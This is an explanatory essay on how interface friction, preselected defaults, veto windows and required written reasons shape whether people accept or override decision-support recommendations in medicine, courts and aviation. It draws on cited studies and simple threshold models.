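# Interface friction, defaults and required reasons for overriding machine recommendations

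## What does it cost to decline a machine recommendation, and who sets that cost?

Decision-support software recommends an action, or warns against one, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Hospitals use it to check prescriptions, courts to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant, and armed forces to propose targets. That person, the reviewer, can accept the recommendation by letting it stand, or decline it by rejecting, changing or setting it aside. One answer often takes more work than the other, and that difference can change what people decide even when the advice is the same.

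Suppose a hospital's software recommends halving a patient's dose of a blood thinner. The doctor can accept the change with one click, but keeping the current dose opens a text box labeled "Reason (required)", and the order won't go through until the doctor types something. On a reversed screen, keeping the current dose would take one click and halving it would open the text box. The patient, the doctor and the software's calculation would be the same. But a doctor who is mildly unsure and has a full waiting room would have a motive, unrelated to the patient's health, to halve the dose on the first screen and keep it unchanged on the second.

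HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a technical standard for connecting decision-support services to hospital record systems, lets the record system determine much of the effort of declining a recommendation. An outside service sends a "card" with one or more suggestions, which the record system displays. The doctor accepts a suggestion, typically by clicking a button. A card the doctor dismisses counts as "overridden", whether or not the doctor picks a reason from a list or adds a free-text comment. The service supplies the list, but the record system controls whether it appears, whether the doctor must choose a reason to proceed, and whether the recommended option is already selected. Two hospitals can therefore buy the same advice but require quite different amounts of effort to refuse it. Under the standard, the message sent back to the service has a field for why a doctor overrode a suggestion but none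 for why a doctor accepted one.

### Overrides, stops and friction

An override is a recorded decision to go against the machine. In medicine, a medication alert usually appears after the doctor has entered an order, so overriding it means continuing with that order despite the warning. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a study of medication alerts, counts an override when the physician leaves the order unchanged, or accepts the alert but then prescribes the same drug to the same patient within 48 hours.

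An override may postpone a decision rather than express disagreement. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. To override it, doctors had to pick a reason from a list, and the reason they picked most often was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement.

A soft stop is a warning that the user can pass, sometimes after giving a reason, while a hard stop is a block that the user cannot pass alone. The default is the outcome if the user changes nothing, and people tend to keep it for reasons beyond saving a click.

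Friction is any effort that an interface or procedure attaches to an answer. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, use the word only for resistance that encourages reflection, not for mere usability barriers. Their definition assumes a benefit that an experiment would have to demonstrate, since a box that makes one doctor think may only make another click the other button to avoid it. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, allow that friction can help or hinder, and this neutral sense is more useful for asking which has happened.

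### Four designs and several kinds of cost

An organisation can require written reasons for declining a recommendation, for accepting it, for both, or for neither. The important quantity for the reviewer is the cost gap, which is how costly declining feels minus how costly accepting feels.

| Who must write a reason | Cheaper answer | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who decline | Accepting | Positive |
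| Only those who accept | Declining | Negative |
| Everyone | Neither, if both boxes demand equal work | About zero |
| Nobody | Neither, if the buttons are alike | About zero |

An accountable justification is a written reason for departing from advice that other people can see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement as well as for disagreement. The two have to take equal effort, though. If a form offers a one-click "I concur" to those who agree and a blank page to those who don't, it asks everyone for a reason but still makes disagreeing much more work than agreeing.

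Besides writing a reason, responding to a recommendation can require extra clicks, a wait or a second login. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) lists delayed predictions, additional access steps and disclosures that take mental effort to absorb. A reviewer may also need someone else's permission, such as a supervisor's signature, and getting it takes time and may lower the reviewer's standing. Permission is sometimes rationed. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models overrides as a limited stock, so using one today leaves fewer for later cases. Declining then carries a burden even if the form takes no time, and the size of that burden depends on how many overrides and how much of the period remain.

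Finally, declining a recommendation exposes people to later scrutiny, because there is a record that someone will read if things go badly. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatric care, doctors were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the machine's. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the images, where anyone who reopens the case will see them.

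Judges, juries and expert witnesses determine liability after the fact, so interface designers can't control it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tried to measure it with a fictional malpractice case. A patient with ovarian cancer is harmed after her doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's advice about her chemotherapy dose, and the advice either matches standard care or departs from it. The raters were 1,202 American adults acting as jurors, 1,358 German adults, and 248 German physicians acting as court-appointed medical experts. All three groups found rejecting standard-care advice less reasonable than accepting it; the American averages on a seven-point scale were 4.74 for rejecting and 5.45 for accepting. Accepting and rejecting non-standard advice received about equal ratings.

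Part of that first difference could be a penalty for unusual treatment, since a doctor who rejects the standard dose gives a non-standard one. Comparing only doctors who gave the non-standard dose removes the effect of that penalty. The Americans rated such a doctor 5.16 when the machine had recommended the dose and 4.74 when the dose went against its advice. German physicians made a similar distinction, but German laypeople hardly made one. Ratings of a written scenario are only indirect evidence about verdicts, but they suggest that agreeing with the machine can give a doctor some protection even when the treatment is identical.

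### A small model of the threshold

How much does a cost gap change a decision? The model that follows is an illustration, and its numbers come from no workplace.

Let q be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that the advice is wrong. Let L be the loss from a wrong acceptance, which is accepting a recommendation that is mistaken, and M the loss from a wrong rejection, which is declining one that is correct. Let g be the cost gap. Accepting has an expected loss of qL. Declining has an expected loss of (1 − q)M, plus the extra cost g. The reviewer does better to decline when qL is larger than (1 − q)M + g, and rearranging gives the rule:

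decline when q > (M + g) / (L + M)

If L = M = 10 and there is no cost gap (g = 0), the threshold is 0.5, so the reviewer declines whenever the advice seems more likely wrong than right. Adding a text box to declining that feels like a cost of 4 raises the threshold to 0.7. The reviewer then has to be 70% sure that the machine is wrong, and accepts advice that seems 60% likely to be wrong. Moving the box to the accepting side makes g = −4 and lowers the threshold to 0.3. Once g reaches L, the threshold reaches 1 and nobody declines, however sure they are that the machine is wrong, because accepting the mistake costs the reviewer no more than declining.

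McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, derive the same threshold from a variant of a fuller model. They also conclude that when every departure from a recommendation carries a fixed penalty, a person may follow advice they are certain is wrong. They think this variant fits cases where a designer imposes the penalty whatever the outcome. For judges and doctors, they prefer a version where the penalty applies only if the departure turns out to be a mistake.

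Exposure to blame differs from a required text box because it penalizes only mistaken departures. A penalty D of this kind adds to M, so the threshold for declining becomes (M + D) / (L + M + D). With L = M = 10, a penalty of 4 gives a threshold of 0.58, compared with 0.7 for a flat charge of 4. A penalty of 10 gives 0.67, whereas a flat charge of 10 stopped all declining. Fear of blame can push the threshold very high, but it won't stop a reviewer who is certain the recommendation is wrong, whereas a sufficiently tedious form can.

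In McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, a larger penalty for overriding the machine never reduces agreement with it, and never improves results as long as the reviewer otherwise wants what the organisation wants. The reviewer may have information that the machine lacks, and the penalty keeps that information out of the decision. They also prove that in some settings, giving a recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

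### Why the gap also weakens the reason to look

So far we have assumed that the reviewer already has an opinion. Usually the reviewer has to open the file and form one, and how much harder it is to decline the recommendation than to accept it affects whether they do.

Suppose that a share p of recommendations is wrong, and that a check costs s and always finds the error. A reviewer who accepts everything unread has an expected loss of pL per case. One who checks pays s every time and, in the share p of cases where an error turns up, pays g to decline. Checking is worthwhile only when

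p(L − g) > s

Suppose a recommendation has a p = 0.1 chance of being wrong, accepting a wrong one loses the reviewer L = 100, checking costs s = 5, and declining costs g more than accepting. If g = 0, a check saves 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, so it is worth doing. If g = 60, a check saves only 0.1 × (100 − 60) = 4, which is less than it costs, so the reviewer stops checking. The saving equals the cost of checking when g = 50.

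A gap of 60 makes it unprofitable to check whether the advice is wrong, although anyone who already knew it was wrong would still decline, because a cost of 60 is better than a loss of 100. People therefore accept every recommendation, including the one in ten that is wrong, and the organisation's log contains no overrides and no sign that anyone suppressed a doubt. A manager could easily read that log as evidence that the software had become reliable.

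The reverse gap can also discourage checking. Friction on accepting makes checking more attractive at first, and with g = −40 the same check saves 14. But if that friction becomes large enough, the reviewer does better to decline everything unread. Suppose that M is also 100. At g = −96, a check reduces the expected loss from wrong rejections by only 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, which is less than the check's cost of 5. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reaches a similar result for people deciding whether to verify what they read. Verification is worthwhile only in a middle band of reliability, and if it costs too much, the band disappears and people do better to either trust or ignore what they read without checking.

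Experiments support the general picture of a person weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five experiments in which people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's explanations were easier to check, and also when a correct answer earned more money. Both effects are in the direction the model predicts, since easier checking lowers s and a larger bonus raises L. The experiments did not vary the cost of declining, so they do not test the specific claim about g.

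An organisation can also change s directly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, finds that a visible reward for verifying makes unchecked delegation less attractive, though by different amounts for workers of different ability. Requiring everyone to write a reason leaves g near zero, but may still encourage checking if a passable reason requires facts from the file, because the reviewer then has to open the file and do part of the work counted in s before deciding.

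### The losses are the reviewer's own

L, M and g are all losses as the reviewer feels them. A loss to the patient or the agency affects the rule only to the extent that it also affects the reviewer, through conscience, professional pride, a performance review or a lawsuit.

People never find out about some of their mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess give the example of a judge who jails a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. Nobody observes what the defendant would have done if released. A manager who rejects a good applicant is in the same position. Suppose, then, that software recommends detention, and that the judge feels a wrongful detention as a loss of 2 and a crime by a released defendant as a loss of 10. Even if declining the recommendation is no more trouble than accepting it, the judge needs to be 83% sure that it is wrong before declining. If declining also requires a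 form that feels like a loss of 2, the threshold rises to 100%. The same form would barely matter to someone who felt both losses fully.

How large g feels to a user is just as hard to judge from the screen. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, most of the few free-text reasons that staff entered were strings such as "S" or "Gjgfh". Filling in the text box took those users about a second, but a junior doctor who expects the head of department to read every entry may worry about an identical box for an afternoon. One way to find out is to ask users. The questionnaire for clinicians in Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza's *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* includes an item on whether it was easy to ignore the system's advice and another on readiness to defend a decision before an outside reviewer.

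### Two effects that look alike in a log

When an organisation adds a text box to the process of declining a recommendation and overrides fall, the friction may have had a threshold effect, in which people need more doubt before they decline but are no better at telling good advice from bad. It may instead have had a scrutiny effect, in which people examine the case more closely and so tell good advice from bad more often.

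Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, has separate measures for how well reviewers tell wrong recommendations from right ones and how reluctant they are to decline. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers decline, and F the share of right recommendations that they decline. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The criterion is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], and a higher value means more reluctance to decline.

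If reviewers decline 60% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones, their sensitivity is about 1.1 and their criterion is 0.3. If adding a text box for reasons changes those rates to 40% and 9%, sensitivity stays at 1.1 but the criterion rises to 0.8, so the box has only raised the threshold for declining. If the rates instead become 75% and 10%, sensitivity rises to about 2.0 and the criterion stays at 0.3, so the box has made reviewers better at telling wrong recommendations from right ones. The total number of overrides may fall in both cases.

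Greater accuracy does not show that the text box is an improvement either, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Before the text box, the reviewers wrongly accept 40 and wrongly reject 180, for a total of 220 mistakes. After the threshold effect, they wrongly accept 60 and wrongly reject 81, for a total of 141. They are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and are more accurate only because they defer more often to a machine that is usually right. If a wrong acceptance does more than about five times the harm of a wrong rejection, the text box has increased the total harm.

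In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no help, some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. All the designs with a recommendation made people readier to say that the theme was present, compared with people working alone, but sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the subject were better at the task, but their criterion, meaning how much evidence they required before saying the theme was present, was no different. Benk and Miller varied the kind of help but not how difficult it was to decline a recommendation, so their experiment doesn't show what effect text boxes have. It does show that an evaluation which reports only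 accuracy can miss a change in how much evidence people require.

To separate the effects, an organisation needs to know which recommendations were wrong and count acceptances of right and wrong advice separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does this for cases in which the person's first decision differed from the machine's. Override totals, which most systems can easily produce, are not enough because they combine rejections of right and wrong advice.

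### Why a designer might want the gap

Making a recommendation harder to decline than to accept can be legitimate, because people often depart from good advice for poor reasons. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) reviews work on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human judgement even where the algorithm performs better. It reports that acceptance depends largely on how confident people feel in their own decisions, which may have little to do with whether they are right. If most departures are mistakes, making them harder will prevent more harm than it causes. McLaughlin and Spiess concede that where the reviewer's priorities already differ from the organisation's, a pull towards the recommendation may improve decisions, even though it wastes some of what the reviewer knows. Asking for reasons can also help with maintenance. HL7 describes acceptances and rejections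 as information that a service can use to improve, and a supplier can learn from a truthful reason for an override which rule to repair.

Making a recommendation harder to accept can counter automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe accepting wrong advice as the most frequent error in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests adding an extra click or a disclaimer at critical points to slow people down. La Rosa and Beretta warn that too much friction leads to frustration and habituation. In medicine, this problem is called alert fatigue, in which people respond less and less to warnings after seeing many of them, especially irrelevant ones. *Unequal Uncertainty* proposes showing a yellow flag only when the model is unsure of its prediction.

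A text box that asks for a reason also reaches only the people about to choose the answer that opens it. If it appears only when a doctor declines a recommendation, any thinking it prompts can catch wrong rejections but very few wrong acceptances, because a doctor who was going to accept a wrong dose never sees it. The reverse holds if it appears only when a doctor accepts. A hospital that wants to stop doctors from accepting bad recommendations is therefore questioning the wrong doctors if it requires reasons only from those who decline.

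## Why do people keep the option that is already selected?

Suppose the hospital in the blood-thinner example scraps its text box. The doctor can now halve the dose or keep it without giving a reason, but "halve the dose" is already ticked when the screen opens. A doctor who wants to keep the dose needs one extra click to change the selection before clicking "Sign". Experiments on defaults suggest that preselecting the lower dose could still change how many patients get it. Psychologists usually explain this effect in one of three ways, and the right remedy depends on which explanation is true.

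### Effort, advice and the starting point

The simplest explanation is effort. Changing the selected option takes at least a click and some thought, and a busy person may only check whether the ticked option is good enough, without comparing it with the alternative. If effort is the only cause, the effect should grow with every extra step needed to switch, nearly vanish when switching is easy, and not depend on who ticked the box.

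People may also read the default as advice, assuming that the designer ticked the option that would be best for them. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) calls this endorsement and cites work by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers, who found that defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer. A machine recommendation is already advice, but a tick beside it suggests that the hospital endorses the software too. A doctor may think a committee of specialists approved the setting when it actually came with the product. If this explanation is right, making it easier to switch would achieve little, but a notice that nobody at the hospital had reviewed the setting might achieve a lot.

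The third explanation, which Jachimowicz and colleagues call endowment, is that people measure gains and losses from the default, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. When the lower dose is ticked, the full dose's added risk of bleeding feels like a loss, whereas when the full dose is ticked, the loss is the protection against clots that the doctor would give up by halving it. The trade-off is the same, but the doctor leans towards whichever dose was ticked, even if switching is effortless and the doctor doesn't trust the software.

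In the threshold model, effort adds to the cost gap g, and endorsement lowers q, the doctor's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. A new starting point changes the losses. Suppose L = M = 10 and the doctor gives double weight to any harm caused by leaving the default. M then becomes 20, and the threshold for declining rises from 0.5 to 0.67, even if accepting and declining take the same number of clicks. A hospital that removes the extra click therefore removes only the part of the effect that comes from effort.

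### How large is the effect?

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons, with 73,675 participants in total, between an opt-out version of a choice, where the option was pre-selected, and an opt-in version, where people had to select it themselves. Pre-selecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by an average of 27 percentage points.

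Results varied widely around this average. The default significantly increased uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in 10, and significantly reduced uptake in 2. About 98% of the variation came from differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. Defaults had larger effects on decisions about buying products and services, and apparently smaller effects on environmental decisions.

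To find out which explanation fits best, two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to involve effort, endorsement or endowment. Higher ratings for endorsement and endowment went with larger effects, while ratings for effort were unrelated to effect size. Effort may still matter, because hardly any of the studies varied it much. Jachimowicz and colleagues contrast these studies with Chile, where people could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later needed a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) pools interventions that add or remove friction, and those that worked through effort had the largest average effect, at 0.52 standard deviations. The two results are compatible if having to visit a notary deters people through effort and a pre-ticked box influences them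 mostly in other ways.

All these figures may be too high, because researchers often leave disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. A method that fills in apparently missing studies even raised their estimate to 0.80. But they advise caution about such tests because the studies' results varied so much.

In 2022 a dispute began about nudges in general, which change how choices are presented but leave every option open. An earlier analysis of 447 effects from 212 publications had found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed those effects with a method that combines several models of how results go unreported, and the average fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, it fell from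 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was about evenly balanced between some average effect and none. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average for that group was 0.23, and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They still named defaults as an exception to the claim in their title. They based this exception on the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

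Other critics object to the average itself. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the pooled studies include a cafeteria that served larger portions of pasta, after which people ate more pasta, and an online experiment that moved vegetarian dishes to their own section of a menu, so an average of the two describes neither. They add that publication bias could also make the effect of defaults look smaller than it is, because researchers may not bother to publish an effect that everyone expects.

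Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages to the corrections' assumption that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Most published effects are small and positive, and a few are large. A bell curve centred near zero fits that pattern only if many studies in which nudges backfired were never published. The pattern would look much the same if nudges rarely backfired, most did very little, and a few did a lot, so published data alone can't show which explanation is true.

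There is little reason here to doubt that some defaults have large effects, but 27 points is not a reliable forecast for a new screen. The default effect was weak or absent in *Framing the Default* (2024), an experiment with one scenario about changing jobs and another about taking medication.

### What defaults do to doctors

In many of these experiments, people chose things they knew little about. Doctors know their subject and can usually opt out with one click, so we might expect them to be harder to influence.

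In late 2014, the University of Pennsylvania's health system added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. If a doctor entered a brand-name drug and left the box blank, the prescription went out for the cheaper generic equivalent. *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options Within the Electronic Health Record* (Patel and colleagues, 2016) reported that the share of generic prescriptions rose from about 75% to 98%. This was a before-and-after comparison and the whole system switched at once, so other changes could have contributed, but few would move prescribing so far. Simmons and colleagues also give generic prescribing by doctors as an example of a large default effect.

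Sharma and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Oncology*) tested a default in a randomised trial of imaging during palliative radiotherapy, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure the cancer. Many patients had imaging at every daily session, although this was generally unnecessary. The trial introduced an order form that defaulted to no daily imaging but let doctors choose a different frequency. Groups of doctors switched to the new form at different times, in random order. The share of treatment courses with daily imaging fell from about 68% to about 32%. Those raw figures include any general decline over the period, but the staggered start let the researchers compare doctors who had switched with doctors who hadn't yet.

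Defaults clearly influenced these doctors despite their expertise. But a doctor who types a famous brand name may just be using the name that comes to mind and have no objection to the generic, so accepting the default needn't mean giving up a considered opinion to save a click. In such cases, the hospital can get the prescription it prefers by making it the default. In the radiotherapy trial, where some doctors probably had firmer views, about a third of courses still included daily imaging.

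Both defaults were also choices that the institutions had good reason to want. The studies therefore show that doctors accept a sensible default, but not how many would notice a harmful one. Measuring that would require pre-selecting wrong answers and counting how many doctors leave unchanged.

### Pre-filled machine output

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) studied 18 people with medical training, 14 of them still students. The participants had to highlight the clinical terms in hospital notes and link each one to the right entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In one stage, most of them received notes that software had already partly annotated. They could accept each annotation with a single click, change it or delete it.

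When the software highlighted a real term but gave it the wrong label, the median annotator accepted 17% of those labels unchanged. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten people accepted the label "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance. Five annotators received highlights on text that shouldn't have been marked, including one that ran across two sentences, and they kept a third of these highlights on average. Nobody in the other groups marked the examples that Levy and colleagues describe, which is good evidence that the pre-filling caused the mistakes.

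Being good at the task did little to stop people from accepting wrong labels. One person who had been more accurate than average in the first stage accepted 58% of the wrong labels, while the person who accepted the fewest, 8%, had been less accurate than average. Flagging some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference either.

The software also affected how people handled the text it had left unmarked. The median annotator working from a pre-filled note found 58% of the terms the software hadn't marked, compared with 74% for those who started from scratch. Unmarked text also has a default, which is to stay unmarked. The annotators didn't notice the change in their own work, and in the exit survey they all said pre-filling had made the remaining terms easier to tag. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions would not show these omissions, because there was no suggestion to reject.

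Pre-filling did have benefits. People accepted more than 99% of the fully correct annotations, while the median person working from scratch got only 86% of the same terms right. The pre-filled notes were also slightly more complete. But the groups were tiny, with three people working from scratch, and no patient's treatment depended on the result. People might take more care with a real prescription, or less at the end of a night shift.

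An earlier stage of the study hints at a design that steers people less. Annotators highlighted a term themselves, and the software then listed ten possible labels without selecting any. They searched for a better label 85% of the time when the normal list didn't contain the right one, compared with 73% when Levy and colleagues had secretly removed a correct label that the software would normally have offered. The two stages differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a list with nothing selected still requires the person to choose.

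A suggestion can act like a default even when no option is preselected. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media with an AI assistant. Whenever a writer paused for a couple of seconds, the assistant suggested a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had set it up to argue either for or against social media. One writer said that suggestions were "more like a default", and another described leaving a suggestion in if it seemed agreeable. Several accepted sentences they wouldn't have written themselves, because the sentences didn't contradict what they meant to say. One of them had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong".

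The suggestions changed the question writers asked themselves from "What do I think?" to "Do I object to this?", and more sentences pass the second test than the first. The suggestions weren't quite defaults, because a default takes effect when people do nothing, and writers could ignore a suggestion. Writers still felt in control because they could edit the text later. A doctor with a pre-filled note has the same reassurance and may be just as slow to make changes.

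Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 earlier writing sessions, some with an assistant and some without. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they tended to write about it, even in the parts they typed themselves. Some of that correlation must arise because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written. The interviews are better evidence that suggestions introduced new ideas, though 19 people's recollections can't show how often that happens.

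### What happens when nobody answers

A doctor with a pre-ticked box still has to click "Sign", but some systems go ahead without a click. When time is short, the most important default is what happens if nobody responds. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two arrangements. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and nothing happens until a person approves it. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action, often within a fixed time.

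Suppose a reviewer receives 100 recommendations an hour, of which 10 are wrong, and has time to check 60. Assume that the reviewer catches every error in those 60 and that the unread 40 are a typical sample, with 4 wrong and 36 right. Under management by exception, the system carries out all 40, including the 4 mistakes, while under management by consent it delays all 40, including the 36 correct actions. Consent is better if a mistaken action does more than nine times as much harm as delaying a correct one.

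Exception can be the right choice. A system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground shouldn't wait for a pilot who may have passed out. But under exception, the number of mistakes depends on how busy the reviewer is. If the flow doubles to 200 recommendations an hour and the reviewer still checks 60, 140 go through unread and 14 of them are wrong, even though neither the software's accuracy nor the reviewer's effort has changed.

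With a veto window, a fixed time in which a person can stop the action, delay also counts as consent. If the window lasts 30 seconds and a proper check takes 60, a reviewer who has a doubt and starts checking immediately will still be reading when the machine acts. The reviewer can act on the doubt only by vetoing first and checking afterwards, which will also stop some good recommendations. Under management by consent, the machine would not act until the reviewer had finished checking and approved the action.

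A time limit on vetoes affects doubtful cases most. People tend to answer quickly when a case looks straightforward and hesitate when something seems off, so time is most likely to run out on the recommendations that most need a second look. It can also run out because the reviewer is on the phone, has a frozen screen or is away from the desk. Unless the system records more than the lack of a veto, its log will show the same entry for a reviewer who agreed, one who was still reading and one who was away.

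Time pressure also strengthens ordinary defaults, where people do give an answer. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments in which defaults had more influence when people had little time to decide, and trivial or no influence when they had more. A short veto window counts silence as agreement, and it may also make people more inclined to go along with the machine.

In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control. Twelve people worked under all three arrangements, supervising one, two or four simulated drones while searching for targets. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others, and nobody knew in advance which they would get. Management by consent had some clear performance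 advantages over both alternatives. Because only twelve people took part, the experiment is better evidence that the arrangement affects performance than of the size of the effect.

People can approve a machine's action without understanding it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed these conflicts, particularly under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They were most likely to miss problems with the automation when it did more than they expected.

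Olson and Sarter's results show that a hurried expert can approve a bad plan without seeing what is wrong with it. They don't show whether management by exception would have done better or worse, because the study didn't test it. Requiring consent prevents a plan from taking effect while the reviewer is absent or still reading. But a reviewer who clicks "Approve" on everything to keep up with the queue lets through the same mistakes as an expired veto window, although the log will name the reviewer.

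## Do written reasons improve judgement, or only discourage the answer that needs them?

A reviewer who approves everything to keep up with the queue still puts their name to each approval, and an organisation may hope that people take more care over decisions that carry their name. A required reason asks more of the reviewer, who has to defend the decision in writing, and somebody may read the defence. Psychologists have studied for decades how people are affected by expecting to defend their decisions. More recent experiments with AI suggestions have tested what happens when people have to do extra work for one answer, or for both.

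### When expecting to justify a decision makes people think

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgements to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999), a review of the research, found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. It makes people criticise their own reasoning mainly when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result.

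People who must justify a decision tend to shift towards their audience's view if they know it, which saves them from working out their own. If they learn that they must justify the decision only after making it, they tend to collect arguments in its favour, which psychologists call defensive bolstering.

A "Reason (required)" box that opens when a doctor keeps a patient's current dose meets these conditions poorly. The first time it appears, the doctor has already decided, so they are more likely to defend the dose than reconsider it. By the tenth time, the doctor knows before opening the file that keeping a dose will require a written reason. Knowing this could encourage careful thought, but it also lets the doctor avoid the box by accepting the recommendation. The doctor can also guess what the audience thinks, because the hospital bought the software and requires a reason only for keeping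 the current dose.

In *Do the Right Thing*, professionals from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Similarly, a junior doctor whose head of department championed the dosing software might write reasons that the head would find acceptable.

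Organisations can also choose what people have to answer for. Under process accountability, a doctor answers for how they reached a decision, for instance whether they checked the patient's kidney function and other drugs. Under outcome accountability, the doctor answers for what happened to the patient. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on evaluating employees, reviews experimental psychology research emphasising the benefits of process accountability, but notes that this research has blind spots.

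Process accountability is attractive when outcomes depend partly on luck or when nobody observes them. For example, a court can't see whether a defendant it jailed would have stayed out of trouble if released. But people can learn to produce the expected paperwork without doing the thinking behind it.

### The answer that is easiest to defend

Having to give reasons can also change which option people choose. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, studied two ways that adding a product to a range affects what consumers choose. In the compromise effect, a product becomes more popular when a more extreme one is added, making it the middle option. In the attraction effect, a product becomes more popular when a clearly inferior version of it is added. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others.

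*Context Effects without Context* (2005) suggests that a shopper who can't decide whether price or quality matters more may find a mid-priced product the easiest to justify, because it offers some of each. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) argue more generally that people facing a difficult choice look for reasons, and sometimes construct them, to justify the choice to themselves and others.

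A machine recommendation comes with a ready-made reason. "The software recommended it" is short, true and hard to attack, whereas "she seems to be doing well on the current dose" invites questions. Declining may therefore be harder than accepting even if both answers require a reason in identical boxes, because the reason for accepting is easier to find. A doctor who disagrees with halving a dose might also compromise by cutting it by a quarter, which looks prudent, even when the medical evidence supports only the full dose or the half dose. Simonson's participants were choosing consumer products, so his experiments did not test either of these predictions about doctors.

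### Accountability and automated advice

In the 1990s, researchers began testing whether accountability would make people check automated advice. An experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, illustrates the problem. In simulated flights, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed buttons at points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate.

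The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. Students with the aid still performed better overall than those without it, because its advice was correct on most events.

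Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that accountability reduced both kinds of error in a similar task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong recommendations. They were accountable whether they had followed the aid or ignored it. The experiment therefore supports accountability for accuracy, but it didn't test requiring an explanation only from those who ignored the aid.

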